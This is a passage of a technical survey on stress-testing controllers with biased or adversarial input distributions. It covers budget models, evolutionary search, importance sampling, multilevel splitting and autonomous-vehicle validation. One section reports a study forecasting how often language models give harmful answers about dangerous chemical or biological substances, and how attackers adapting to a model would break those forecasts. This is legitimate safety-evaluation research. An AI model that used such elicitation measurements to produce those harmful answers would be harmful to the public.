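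One nat is a very large budget when failures are rare. Raising the failure probability from p to q takes roughly q ln(q/p) nats, and the logarithm grows so slowly that reaching the same q from a very small p takes little more than from a moderately small one. In the example, one nat lets the adversary make failures 95,000 times as common. Raising the failure probability by a factor of 1,000, the cap, to 0.001 takes only 0.0059 nats. To keep the failure probability below 0.001 against an adversary with one nat, p would have to be about 10⁻⁴³⁸, which no test could confirm.

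Relative entropy does not always allow more than a cap. An adversary that puts all its probability on the worst thousandth of P stays within a cap of 1,000, but its relative entropy is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, so a lower limit on relative entropy would rule it out. The cap limits how much each instance's probability can increase, while relative entropy limits an average over the whole distribution. If failures are the main concern, the cap is easier to interpret because the result is kp.

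The models also differ on instances that have zero probability under P. A cap can't raise a probability of zero, and relative entropy becomes infinite if Q gives such an instance positive probability. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), an earlier review with the same title as Kuhn and colleagues' survey, calls a change from zero to positive probability "popping". Total variation and contamination both allow popping. If the tester estimates P from driving logs that happen to contain no fog, an adversary under a cap or a relative-entropy limit could never add any.

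Contamination therefore suits an attacker or a new source of traffic that controls a known share of the inputs. A cap suits gradual change, in which familiar conditions become more or less common. Relative entropy is mathematically convenient, and it is reasonable when failures vary in severity and very rare events don't cause most of the damage. For rare failures, its budget must be far smaller than one nat.

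### Natural selection as a tilt

An idealised evolutionary search produces the exponential tilt exactly. Imagine an infinite population drawn from P, in which an instance with severity s(x) leaves offspring in proportion to e^(βs(x)). The offspring are exact copies, with no mutation or crossover. If Q_t is the distribution in generation t, the next one is

Q_{t+1}(x) = Q_t(x)e^(βs(x)) / (the average of e^(βs(X)) under Q_t)

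The search starts from Q_0 = P, and each generation multiplies the weight of instance x by e^(βs(x)). After t generations the weight is P(x)e^(βts(x)), so the population is the tilt Q_λ with λ = βt. The population at each generation is therefore the most damaging distribution at its relative entropy from P, and running the search longer is equivalent to giving the adversary a larger budget.

With p = 10⁻⁶ and β = 1, a failing instance leaves e ≈ 2.7 times as many offspring as a harmless one. Failures make up 14% of the population after 12 generations, 55% after 14 and 98.5% after 18. The one-nat budget corresponds to about 11.6 generations.

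Other selection rules correspond to other adversaries. Keeping the half of the instances on which the controller performs worse, and duplicating each one, is the best move for an adversary with a cap of 2, who can at most double any instance's probability. Ten generations of this leave the worst 1/1,024 of the original population, as a cap of 1,024 would. CC-Fuzz's rank weights, which give the top trace in a group of 25 about 6.6 times an equal share of the draws, also work more like a cap than a tilt.

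Real searches differ from the ideal partly because their populations are finite. An infinite population always contains failures that occur in one instance per million, but a first generation of 500 has only a 0.05% chance of containing any. Selection can't multiply an instance that isn't in the population, so the search has to reach it by mutation or crossover.

Because of those operators, selection tilts a distribution that reflects mutation as well as P. For example, if an instance is a string of bits and mutation flips bits at random, mutation alone eventually makes all strings equally likely, whatever P was. The starting population, like CC-Fuzz's generated traces, may not come from P either. A tester therefore cannot treat the share of failures in a final population as the highest failure probability under any stated budget, or convert it directly into p.

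One remedy is to put P into the score. Maximising

λs(x) + ln P(x)

finds the instance with the highest probability under the tilt, a trade-off between severity and likelihood much like the one in adaptive stress testing. To draw from the whole tilt instead of finding its peak, a tester can use a variant of simulated annealing with λ held fixed, which accepts a mutation that lowers this score by d with probability e^(−d). If each mutation is as likely as its reverse and mutations can reach every valid instance, the search eventually visits instances in the proportions given by Q_λ. It may take very long to do so, for the same reason that other searches miss isolated failures.

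### Hard distributions in the theory of algorithms

Theorists used biased distributions long before anyone applied them to learned controllers. In 1977 Andrew Yao proved that, for any finite set of instances and algorithms, the average cost of the best randomised algorithm on its worst instance equals the average cost of the best deterministic algorithm on the hardest distribution of instances.

Suppose a controller must choose one of two links, and an adversary jams one of them. A controller that always uses the same link fails every time if the adversary jams that link, while one that chooses at random fails half the time. No controller can guarantee a lower failure rate, because every controller fails half the time when the adversary jams each link with probability 1/2. A tester can use a hard distribution in the same way to tell a difficult task from a weak controller. Once the controller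 is fixed, though, an unrestricted adversary gains nothing from using a distribution, because the average failure rate cannot exceed the rate on the worst instance.

*Beyond competitive analysis* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2000) applied limits on the distribution to online algorithms. It proposed the *diffuse adversary* in response to complaints that the standard worst-case comparison was too crude. Its example was paging, in which a computer keeps a limited number of pages in fast memory and must discard one to load another. The adversary chooses a distribution for each request based on all earlier requests, but cannot give any page a probability above a set limit. The paper proved that discarding the least recently used page is the best deterministic rule under any such limit, but did not determine how well the rule performs.

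Young, in *On-Line Paging against Adversarially Biased Random Inputs*, estimated this to within about a factor of two and found a sharp threshold. The measure is the number of discards relative to a schedule that knows all future requests. With room for 100 pages, Young's formulas give the following:

- If no page can have a probability above 0.5%, the rule makes at most 3.4 times as many discards as that schedule.
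- If the limit is 2%, the adversary can force at least 55 times as many.

With the tighter limit, the adversary must spread each request over at least 200 pages, and no schedule can avoid many of the resulting discards. With the looser limit, it can concentrate on pages the rule has just discarded. The threshold lies near 1%, or one divided by the number of pages that fit. The best randomised strategies avoid this problem because their ratio never exceeds about 5.2. A tester who reports results for only one budget could easily miss such a threshold.

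*Smoothed analysis* limits the adversary by adding noise to its choice. Spielman and Teng, in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, define the smoothed cost as

the maximum over x of E_r[T(x + σ‖x‖r)]

Here T is the running time, r is a random vector and σ sets the amount of noise relative to the size of the input, ‖x‖. Setting σ to zero gives the ordinary worst case. The method was developed to explain why the simplex algorithm, a standard way to allocate limited resources, is fast in practice even though researchers had constructed inputs on which it takes exponential time. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the algorithm takes polynomial time on average when slight noise is added to any input the adversary chooses.

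Testers can apply the same idea to any instance they find by adding small random changes, such as a fraction of a millisecond to each packet time, and rerunning the controller many times. If the failure disappears in almost every copy, it depends on a coincidence that real noise would usually prevent. A failure that persists in most copies occurs across a region of similar instances, so ordinary noise will not remove it.

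The *universal distribution* shows how strong an adversary can become without choosing any particular instance. It gives instance x a probability proportional to

m(x) = 2^(−K(x))

where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. Patterned instances therefore get far more probability than random-looking ones. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the key property, which is that every computable distribution f satisfies f(x) < 2^c · m(x) for all x, with a constant c that depends on how long a program f needs. In other words, every computable distribution obeys a cap relative to this one, and simple distributions obey a lower cap.

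Ming Li and Paul Vitányi used this distribution to show that good average performance can require good worst-case performance. In the version of the theorem that *Average-Case Complexity* presents, if an efficient method errs on a small enough fraction of instances of each length under a universal distribution, then some efficient method solves every instance. The proof uses a short description of a bad instance, "the first instance of length n on which this method errs". A short program can find that instance by trying every instance in order, so the instance has a substantial probability.

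An evolutionary search is also a short program that outputs bad instances, so the theorem has some bearing on testing. An instance that looks random may still be the predictable output of a search. But the universal distribution cannot be computed, and the description of the bad instance must include the controller, which can make the guaranteed probability uselessly small for a neural network with millions of weights. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) describes later versions of the distribution that count only programs with a limited running time. These still dominate every distribution that an efficient program can sample from, and such distributions are closer to what a real adversary could produce.

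### RAISE

*RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) combines a limited adversary with evolutionary search. A language model writes rules for online bin packing. Every five generations, a genetic algorithm looks for a mixture of item sizes on which the best current rule does badly. RAISE then adds an instance drawn from that mixture to the training set and rescores all the rules.

Searching directly over the sizes of 5,000 items would be slow, so each candidate is a list of 18 numbers between 0 and 1. Nine set positive or negative weights for nine basic shapes, such as mostly small items, mostly large items or a sharp peak at one size. Eight adjust those shapes, and the last changes the number of items by up to 10%. The program adds the combined shape to the average training distribution.

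The permitted set contains everything within a fixed radius ρ of a training instance. Distance is the mean absolute difference between the entries of two lists. If a candidate v lies outside the set, RAISE finds the nearest training instance b and pulls the candidate back to the edge:

b + (ρ / d(v, b)) · (v − b)

For example, if the radius is 0.002 and the candidate v is 0.01 away from b, the new candidate lies a fifth of the way from b to v. Liu and colleagues expect the hardest permitted instances to lie near the edge, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

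The search runs eight candidates for four generations, or 32 evaluations in total. It keeps the four most damaging candidates each time and fills the next generation by crossover and small random changes. This is truncation selection, but the crossover and random changes move the population away from the ideal cap. With so few evaluations, the search may also fall well short of the worst permitted distribution.

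Liu and colleagues trained the rules on five instances and tested them on five other families of item sizes. The figures below give the average percentage of extra bins used, relative to a simple lower limit, for 5,000 items and bins of capacity 200:

| Rule | Extra bins |
|---|---|
| EoH, evolved by a language model without an adversary | 4.78% |
| Best Fit, written by hand | 1.95% |
| EoH-S, evolved on 128 varied instances | 1.83% |
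| RAISE, radius 0.001 | 2.86% |
| RAISE, radius 0.002 | 1.67% |
| RAISE, radius 0.005 | 2.02% |
| RAISE, radius 0.010 | 1.93% |

RAISE beat EoH by a wide margin at every radius, so training against the adversary clearly helped. Its advantage over Best Fit is much less certain. It did worse than that simple rule at two of the four radii, and its results vary across radii with no clear pattern, which suggests that chance differences between runs matter. The main comparison uses 0.002, the radius that did best on these same test families, which favours RAISE. On job scheduling and vehicle routing, where Liu and colleagues used only that radius, the gains over EoH were around 1% or less, and EoH was slightly ahead with 15 vehicles.

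It is also unclear how much the limit on distance contributed. Liu and colleagues report that the full system used 1.95% extra bins across all test sizes. A version without the limit used 2.01%, which suggests that the limit hardly matters, but a version that skipped the step of pulling candidates back to the edge used 5.96%, which suggests that it is essential. As described, both versions remove the restriction on how far a candidate can go, so it is hard to see why their results differ so much.

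Liu and colleagues call their method an "engineering approximation" of distributional robustness. The adversary picks the worst mixture near a training instance, but the method selects rules by their mean score over all the instances collected so far, because using the minimum score made selection unstable. The radius is also hard to interpret because its effect depends on the number of entries. If the entries were the shares of items in 200 size classes, a mean difference of 0.002 would total 0.4, which is enough to change the sizes of 20% of the items. With 20 classes, the same radius would allow changes to only 2%.

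### Justifying the size of the budget

A budget is easiest to justify when a tester can measure what it describes. For contamination, that is the share of inputs an attacker controls, counted in whole instances. If outsiders submit one in every thousand jobs to a cluster, ε = 0.001 is a reasonable start when each instance is a single job. If an instance is instead a sequence of 1,000 jobs, about 63% of instances will contain at least one job from an outsider.

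Past changes in the distribution can suggest a value for the cap k. If heavy rain falls in 1% of driving hours over a typical year and in 12.5% during the wettest month on record, k must be at least 12.5 to allow that month. Finer categories need larger caps. If glare also becomes 12.5 times as common that month, and rain and glare are independent, the two together become about 156 times as common. A cap based on rain alone would then exclude a month that occurred.

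For a controller that runs for many steps, the tester also has to decide whether the budget applies to each step or to the whole run. With a limit of 1.1 per step, the ratios can multiply to 1.1^100, or about 13,800, over 100 steps. *ACReL* (2021) argues for a budget over the whole run, because per-step limits are hard to set when the adversary may use the full allowance at every step. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) shows that if the ratios can multiply to at most k over the run, the worst average cost is the CVaR at level 1/k.

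The amount of data can set the budget when the uncertainty is about P itself. Kuhn and colleagues describe a set of distributions Q that make the observed data sufficiently likely. The set is defined by a reversed relative entropy, D(P̂‖Q) ≤ r, where P̂ holds the frequencies in the data. If N independent runs contained no failure, the constraint becomes −ln(1 − q) ≤ r. Choosing r = 3/N then limits q to about 3/N, which is the rule of three again. The reversed form also allows Q to include failures that the data lacks. But it covers only the uncertainty from a small sample, not changes in conditions after the data was collected.

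Monitoring limits how long a bias can last. If the operator logs every failure, a failure probability of 0.095 would produce at least one failure within 30 runs with 95% probability, while a failure probability of 0.001 would take about 3,000 runs. An operator who can stop the system after the first failure might reasonably ignore a sustained bias that raises the failure probability to 0.095, but not if the first failure is a fatal crash.

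Often none of these arguments gives a single convincing number, but a tester can instead report the budget at which the system stops being acceptable. Under a cap of k, the failure probability is at most τ for every permitted Q exactly when p ≤ τ/k. If p = 10⁻⁶ and the tolerance τ is one failure in 10,000, the break-even cap is 100, and the people responsible for the system can judge whether its failing conditions could become a hundred times as common. This still requires a good estimate of p. By the rule of three, random testing alone would need about three million runs without a failure to support the figure of 10⁻⁶.

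## Estimating failure rates from biased tests

An evolutionary search might find hundreds of failures in a few thousand runs, but the share of failures in its final population is not an estimate of p, the failure rate on natural instances. Searches on two controllers can each end with 95% of the population causing failures, even if one controller fails on one in a thousand natural instances and the other on one in a billion. Once a search has found a failure, selection multiplies it just as fast in both cases.

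To correct for this bias, a tester would need the probability Q(x) with which the search produced each instance. A formula gives Q(x) for an idealised search that yields an exponential tilt. For a real CC-Fuzz trace, the tester would have to add up the probabilities of every sequence of random draws, selections and mutations that could have produced it. It is much easier to choose a biased distribution with known probabilities and draw fresh test instances from it.

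### Weighting each failure

Let f(x) be the chance that the system fails on instance x. The failure probability is the average of f under P, and multiplying and dividing by Q(x) turns it into an average under Q:

p = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · f(x) = E_Q[w(X) f(X)], where w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)

In *importance sampling*, the tester draws n instances from Q, runs the system on each, adds up the importance weights w of the runs that failed, and divides by n. The expected value of this estimate is exactly p, provided Q can produce every natural instance that might cause a failure.

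Suppose a driving program fails only in fog and in low sun:

| Conditions (illustrative) | Natural share | Chance of failure | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Fog | 0.1% | 10% | 0.0001 |
| Low sun | 1% | 1% | 0.0001 |

The true failure rate p is 0.0002, so 1,000 random runs would contain no failure 82% of the time. The tester instead does 40% of the runs in fog and 40% in low sun. On average, 40 runs fail in fog, each with weight 0.001/0.4 = 0.0025, and 4 fail in low sun, each with weight 0.01/0.4 = 0.025. The weights of the failed runs add up to 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0002. The raw failure share, 4.4%, is 220 times too high.

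The same runs can also estimate the failure probability under other conditions. If fog becomes 12.5 times as common one month, the tester multiplies the fog weights by 12.5 and gets 0.00135 without running new tests.

### When the tests miss a region

Now suppose the tester knows that fog causes failures but not that low sun does, and makes 80% of the runs foggy and only 0.1% sunny. About 80 runs fail in fog, each with weight 0.00125, and they contribute the correct 0.0001 to the estimate. A thousand runs include about one with low sun, which has a 1% chance of failing. So 99% of the time the tester sees no low-sun failure and reports 0.0001, half the true value. The other 1% of the time, a single failure with a weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 0.01, or 50 times the true value. The estimate is still right on average over many repetitions of the whole test, but a tester normally runs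 it only once.

The wrong estimate also looks precise. With 80 failures of equal weight, the usual formula gives a relative error of about 11%, because it measures only the variation among the failures that occurred.

*Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) shows the same effect in a simple model of fluid convection driven by random noise. Two groups of noise patterns push the system out of its safe region. Over 100 repetitions, plain random sampling gave an average failure rate estimate of 0.0034, and the estimates varied by 17%. Sampling biased toward both groups gave the same average and varied by 8.3%. Sampling biased toward only one group varied least, by 5.5%, but its average was 0.0018, about half that of the other two methods.

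Drawing one run in ten from P keeps Q(x) at or above P(x)/10, so no weight exceeds 10. The expected error is then no greater than that of random testing with a tenth of the runs. However, this does little to find the low-sun failures.

### Choosing the biased distribution

If the outcome of each run depends only on the instance, the best possible Q is P restricted to the failing instances. Every run then fails and has weight p, so a single run gives p exactly. But writing down this Q requires already knowing p and all the failing instances.

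The *cross-entropy method* adjusts the sampling distribution in steps. As Corso and colleagues describe it, the tester starts with a simple family of distributions, such as normal distributions with adjustable means. In each round, the tester draws instances, keeps the worst 1% to 20%, and refits the distribution to them using importance weights. This resembles an evolutionary search, except that the tester can always calculate the probability of each new instance from a formula.

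A tester who has run an evolutionary search can build Q around the failures it found, but the most severe failure is usually a poor centre because it may be extremely improbable. When Beck and Zuev centred their sampling on a failure picked at random, the estimates varied by 132%, compared with 8.3% when they centred it on the most probable failure among 1,000 random samples.

Having many random inputs also causes problems. Their biased sampling was accurate with 10 inputs but strongly underestimated the failure probability as the number approached 100. A CC-Fuzz trace has thousands of inputs.

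### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues built Q from a learned failure predictor. Training it directly on the finished humanoid controller would have required many falls, each taking 110,000 episodes to observe. Earlier versions of the controller fell far more often, and their results were already in the training log, so the team trained the predictor on those results. It estimates f(x) from the starting condition, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training procedure was adding to the controller's actions.

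They proved that the best biased distribution is

Q(x) ∝ P(x) · √f(x)

The square root appears because f(x) can lie between 0 and 1, since randomness that the tester doesn't control affects the outcome. The variance of the estimate depends on Σ P(x)² f(x)/Q(x), and this formula for Q makes that sum as small as possible. Suppose one instance always fails and another, equally common, fails 1% of the time. Under the formula, the tester runs the first 10 times as often as the second. If the tester sampled in proportion to f instead, the first would run 100 times as often, and each failure of the second would carry 100 times the weight of a failure of the first.

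The procedure needs only draws from P:

1. Draw a starting condition from P and accept it with probability √f(x). Otherwise, draw again.
2. Run the controller from the accepted condition. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
3. After all the runs, divide the total by their number and multiply by the average of √f over a large set of draws from P.

The last step requires running only the predictor, not the controller. A predictor trained on weaker controllers tends to overestimate probabilities, but if it overestimates every one by a factor of ten, the factor cancels out. Errors in the relative values make the estimate less efficient but leave it correct on average, as long as the predicted probabilities stay above zero.

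Uesato and colleagues tested five humanoid controllers and five for a racing simulator, where the instance is a track described by 12 numbers and hitting a wall counts as failure. To search for a failure, they drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses at a time and ran only the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate p, they used the procedure above and required the result to be within a factor of three of the truth 95% of the time:

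| Task | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, random testing (median) | 1,000 episodes | 110,000 episodes |
| Find one failure, predictor (median) | 5 episodes | 33 episodes |
| Median saving | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Estimate p, random testing | 11,000 episodes | 510,000 episodes |
| Estimate p, predictor | 750 episodes | 15,000 episodes |

The predictor reduced the number of episodes by a much smaller factor when estimating p, about 14 on driving and 34 on the humanoid. An estimate has to cover all the common kinds of failure, whereas a search can stop at the first failure. The savings in time were also smaller than the savings in episodes. Finding a humanoid failure took 77 hours with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, but training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the whole process was 61 times faster.

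### Do weak and strong agents fail alike?

The method relies on the finished controller failing in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. Uesato and colleagues partly tested this by rerunning the humanoid from every starting pose that had caused a fall in training, most recent first. This took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall, fewer than random testing but about 300 times as many as the predictor needed. For one of the five controllers, none of the old poses caused a fall. The patterns among the earlier failures were therefore a much better guide than the exact poses. Similarly, Xu and colleagues' parking controller had learned to handle more than half of its logged failures.

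As with DreamTest's surrogate, a kind of failure that is missing from the log is more dangerous. A beginner that always drives slowly will never skid on a fast bend, so the tests would usually miss tracks that cause skids, just as with the low sun.

Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor covered the failures well, because its estimates matched those from 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones. That is good evidence for these controllers, but a factor of three is a loose standard for a match. A predictor that missed half of all failures would give an estimate of p/2 and still pass. They also report a clear advantage over random testing at other tolerances, which makes a gap that large less likely. For a controller that fails once in a billion episodes, this check would need too many random episodes to be practical.

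They suggest running random tests alongside the predictor's tests. If the random tests find several failures, the tester uses the random estimate, and otherwise uses the predictor's estimate. This takes at most twice as many tests as random testing alone, but it doesn't protect against a kind of failure that the predictor misses and that is too rare for the random tests to find.

### Multilevel splitting

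*Multilevel splitting*, which Corso and colleagues trace to Kahn and Harris in 1951, works much like an evolutionary search but keeps track of probabilities. It divides one rare event into a series of fairly common ones. If a₁ < a₂ < … < a_L are rising levels of severity and a_L is the level that counts as failure, then

p = P(s > a₁) · P(s > a₂ | s > a₁) · … · P(s > a_L | s > a_{L−1})

Six factors of one in ten give one in a million. A version known as subset simulation sets the levels as it goes:

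1. Draw 1,000 instances from P and run the system on each.
2. Keep the worst 100. The severity that separates them from the rest becomes the next level, which about a tenth of the previous distribution exceeds.
3. Refill the population to 1,000 with mutated copies of the survivors. Accept each mutation with probability P(new)/P(old), or always if the new instance is more probable. Then run the system, and undo the mutation if severity has fallen below the level.
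4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the population fails. Multiply that share by one tenth for each level passed.

Step 3 distinguishes this method from a genetic algorithm, whose mutation and crossover pull the population away from P. If each mutation is as likely as its reverse, the acceptance rule keeps the population distributed like P restricted to instances above the current level.

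For independent samples, the squared relative error of the splitting estimate is about L(1 − q)/(nq), where L is the number of levels, n the population and q the share kept at each level. With L = 6, n = 1,000 and q = 0.1, the failure probability p is about 10⁻⁶ and the squared relative error is 0.054, so the relative error is about 23%. Splitting uses 6,000 runs to reach this accuracy. Plain random sampling has a squared relative error of 1/(Np) after N runs, so it would need roughly 19 million. At p = 10⁻⁹, splitting would need about 13,500 runs for the same accuracy, and random sampling 19 billion.

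In practice the samples are not independent, because mutated copies resemble their parents. Beck and Zuev estimate that this makes the squared error about four times larger, which raises the error from 23% to about 46%. Splitting still needs about 800 times fewer runs than random sampling to reach that accuracy.

Theory supports the method under ideal conditions. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) proved in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* that a version that sets its own levels gives the right answer on average. Bréhier (2015) found in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* that equal factors give the smallest error for a fixed number of levels. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) found that keeping any share from 10% to 30% gives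 similar efficiency, and *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) still uses that range.

Splitting ideally uses a score that varies continuously. With a pass-or-fail score, there is usually no worst tenth of runs to keep. Uesato and colleagues gave this as their reason for not using splitting. But they defined a fall by the height of the robot's head, so the lowest height in each run could have served as a graded score. It is unclear whether that score would have dropped gradually enough before a fall.

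A graded score can also mislead the search. If near misses in fog score highly but instances near the low-sun failures score poorly, the first selection will probably discard those low-sun instances. The population then moves toward the fog failures, and the estimate omits the low-sun failures. Repeating the search reveals the problem only if some runs reach the low-sun region.

When an instance unfolds over time, a tester can also split the run. The simulator saves its state when the run crosses a level, then continues from there several times with new disturbances. CC-Fuzz similarly keeps the start of a trace and redraws the rest. Splitting a run avoids simulating its opening again, but in Beck and Zuev's example it gave an estimate of zero for some very rare failures that the mutation version still found.

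### Accelerated tests of vehicles

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied importance sampling to whole drives in traffic. The surrounding vehicles mostly behave as real drivers do, but at selected moments a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre.

The weight of a drive is the product of the ratios at all its decisions. If a driver naturally brakes hard once in 1,000 such moments and the test raises this to one in ten, braking multiplies the weight by 0.01 and not braking multiplies it by 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. Fifty moments without braking would multiply it by about 185. Changing the odds at every moment would make the weights vary widely, so it helps to keep the natural odds at most moments.

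Dangerous moments are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. Feng and colleagues kept only the data from those moments, which in one experiment meant discarding 99.3% of the time steps, and the network then learned to cause crashes. To estimate p, they rewarded the network for reducing the variance of the estimate rather than for causing crashes.

On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to the chosen precision took 190 million drives of 400 metres in natural traffic and an average of 91,000 in biased traffic. The raw crash rate was about 20,000 times higher in the biased tests, at 3.21 × 10⁻³ per drive compared with 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ in natural traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the experiment, including for separate types of crash.

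A high crash count is a poor sign of a good test. In one variant, Feng and colleagues trained the network on drives generated by its own current policy. Crashes in the tests rose sharply, but the weighted estimate of the failure rate was too low.

Several of the same researchers have since tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. At that rate, 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving would produce about 30 crashes, so an accelerated test is hardly needed. Accelerated testing is far more valuable for a car close to human performance, but the results are also harder to check.

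All these estimates depend on P. If drivers in the traffic model brake hard once in 1,000 moments but real drivers do so once in 100, the estimate for crashes that start with hard braking will be about ten times too low, and more runs will not correct this. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) calls realism in both driving behaviour and the mix of scenes critical for this reason, and uses records of real crashes to guide its simulated traffic.

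*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures the volume of dangerous scenarios, as Part-X does, instead of using P. This removes the need for large amounts of driving data, but calculating the crash rate requires weighting that volume by how often each scenario occurs.

### Extrapolating from a random sample

A tester can also estimate the rate of rare failures from random tests alone, if those tests show how close each instance came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model may answer the same query differently each time, so a query that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and it corresponds to f(x).

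Let q_n be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large n

−ln q_n ≈ C · n^(−k)

with constants C and k that depend on the model and the behaviour. Jones and colleagues fit them to the ten highest probabilities in a small random sample and extend the curve to larger n. For example, suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 0.03% and the one-in-1,000 query 1.8%. Then −ln q_n has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with each factor of ten, the one-in-10,000 query has a probability of 13.5% and the one-in-100,000 query 37%. A test of 1,000 queries that produced no harmful answer would therefore have warned of one to come.

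In their main experiment, they forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful answer about dangerous chemical or biological substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the probabilities rather than only the highest. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% within a factor of ten, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer should treat one forecast of this kind as a rough warning, not a measured rate.

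The forecasts were better when Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from one model and counted how many contained useful instructions. In that setting, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they always assumed that users would send the same mix of queries as in the test. An attacker who adapts to the model would break that assumption.

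Extrapolation needs a graded measure, but no biased distribution or weights. A controller that always does the same thing on the same instance has an f(x) of either 0 or 1, so a tester would have to extrapolate from severity, for example from the closest approach in each drive to the chance of a collision. The curve can predict only collisions that develop from near misses like those in the sample. A driving program that brakes well in every ordinary test but freezes when two warnings arrive in the same millisecond would produce no such near misses, so the forecast would omit that failure.

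## Using the instances found to repair the system

Once a search has found a failure, developers can repair the system in three ways. They can work out the cause and change the controller's rule by hand, as Ray and Seshan did with BBR's stall. If the controller is learned, they can retrain it on the failure. They can also add a small separate program that monitors the controller while it runs and corrects its actions when conditions resemble the failure.

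### Fixing the rule

To fix a rule by hand, an engineer has to know why it fails, and a bad instance seldom makes that obvious. Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, point out that researchers have mostly improved networking rules by finding root causes, as MetaOpt's developers did when they designed a better version of demand pinning. Karimi and colleagues then tested whether a language model could do the same job.

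Karimi and colleagues started from demand pinning on a network of 20 sites. FunSearch would normally score each new version of the rule on random demands, but they instead showed the model demands that MetaOpt had found to be especially bad for the original rule, along with the size of each gap. These demands improved the worst case by at least 20% in a single step of the search. Random demands rarely trigger the worst failures, so scoring on them does little to favor a version that fixes those failures.

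Their full system, Robusta, also explains the failures by listing where the rule's routes differ from the optimal ones, for example where the rule sent traffic through a congested hub that a longer route would have avoided. Long lists of examples and explanations made the model perform worse, so one call to the model looks for a pattern and another turns it into short suggestions. Robusta also sorts the bad demands into five regions and develops a separate rule for each. In one region, a few large demands shared bottlenecks with many small ones. The original rule routed the small demands first and left too little room for the large ones, so the new rule starts with the largest.

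On 1,500 held-out sets of demands, Robusta reduced the worst gap to 0.5% of the original rule's worst gap, while FunSearch with random demands reduced it to 14%. This 28-fold difference reflects Robusta's use of regions and suggestions as well as its choice of demands.

However, Karimi and colleagues searched for bad demands only against the original rule, because MetaOpt needs a mathematical description of a rule and the language models they tried could not supply one. The results therefore show that the new rules handle the old failures, but the new rules may have failures of their own. The gain was also smaller on a network of 196 sites, where the worst gap was 27% with the new rules and 46% with the original. An operator can limit the risk by running both the old and new rules on each input and using the better result. This never does worse than the old rule alone, though it takes more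 computing.

### Training while the search continues

A neural network has no written rule to edit, so the developer retrains it. A fixed set of failures soon stops being useful for training because the controller learns to handle them. In *co-evolution*, the developer alternates between searching for instances that are hard for the current controller and training the controller on them.

In *Scenario Co-Evolution for Reinforcement Learning on a Grid World Smart Factory Domain*, Gabor, Sedlmeier and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated robot this way. The robot carries five items between workstations on a 7 by 8 grid and has to avoid four obstacles, whose positions make up the instance. A genetic algorithm keeps 500 layouts and favours those on which the robot earns the least reward, excluding those that make the task impossible. The robot trains once on each layout, and the algorithm then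 runs for another 500 generations.

On 1,000 random layouts, this robot completed the task more often than one trained only on random layouts. It also scored slightly higher for the same computing time, although that comparison used single runs. Gabor and colleagues call this the "exam effect", because a robot that can solve hard layouts can usually solve easy ones too. Most of the benefit disappeared when rounds of training were only 5 or 10 generations apart, partly because the robot kept training on nearly the same layouts.

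The 100 hardest layouts were also much harder than random ones for a separately trained robot, so they did not just exploit one robot's weaknesses. But the task has at most 367,290 layouts (four obstacles on 56 squares), so a long search can cover much of the space, which is impossible for traffic scenarios. Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019), in *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement*, also searched for environments that minimise an agent's reward and used their method to change the mix of training environments.

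Duan, Liu and colleagues, in *ACEvo*, have a language model write programs for both sides. Some programs help solve routing problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, and others generate the problems. Each round favours solvers that do well on the current problems and generators that make the solvers do badly. The figures below show how much longer the tours were than the best known ones:

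| Test problems | ACEvo's solver | Best of five other solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 400 cities | 0.86% | 0.74% |
| Standard, 1,000 cities | 1.66% | 1.65% |
| ACEvo's hard set, 400 cities | 5.48% | 7.29% |
| ACEvo's hard set, 1,000 cities | 7.67% | 7.79% |

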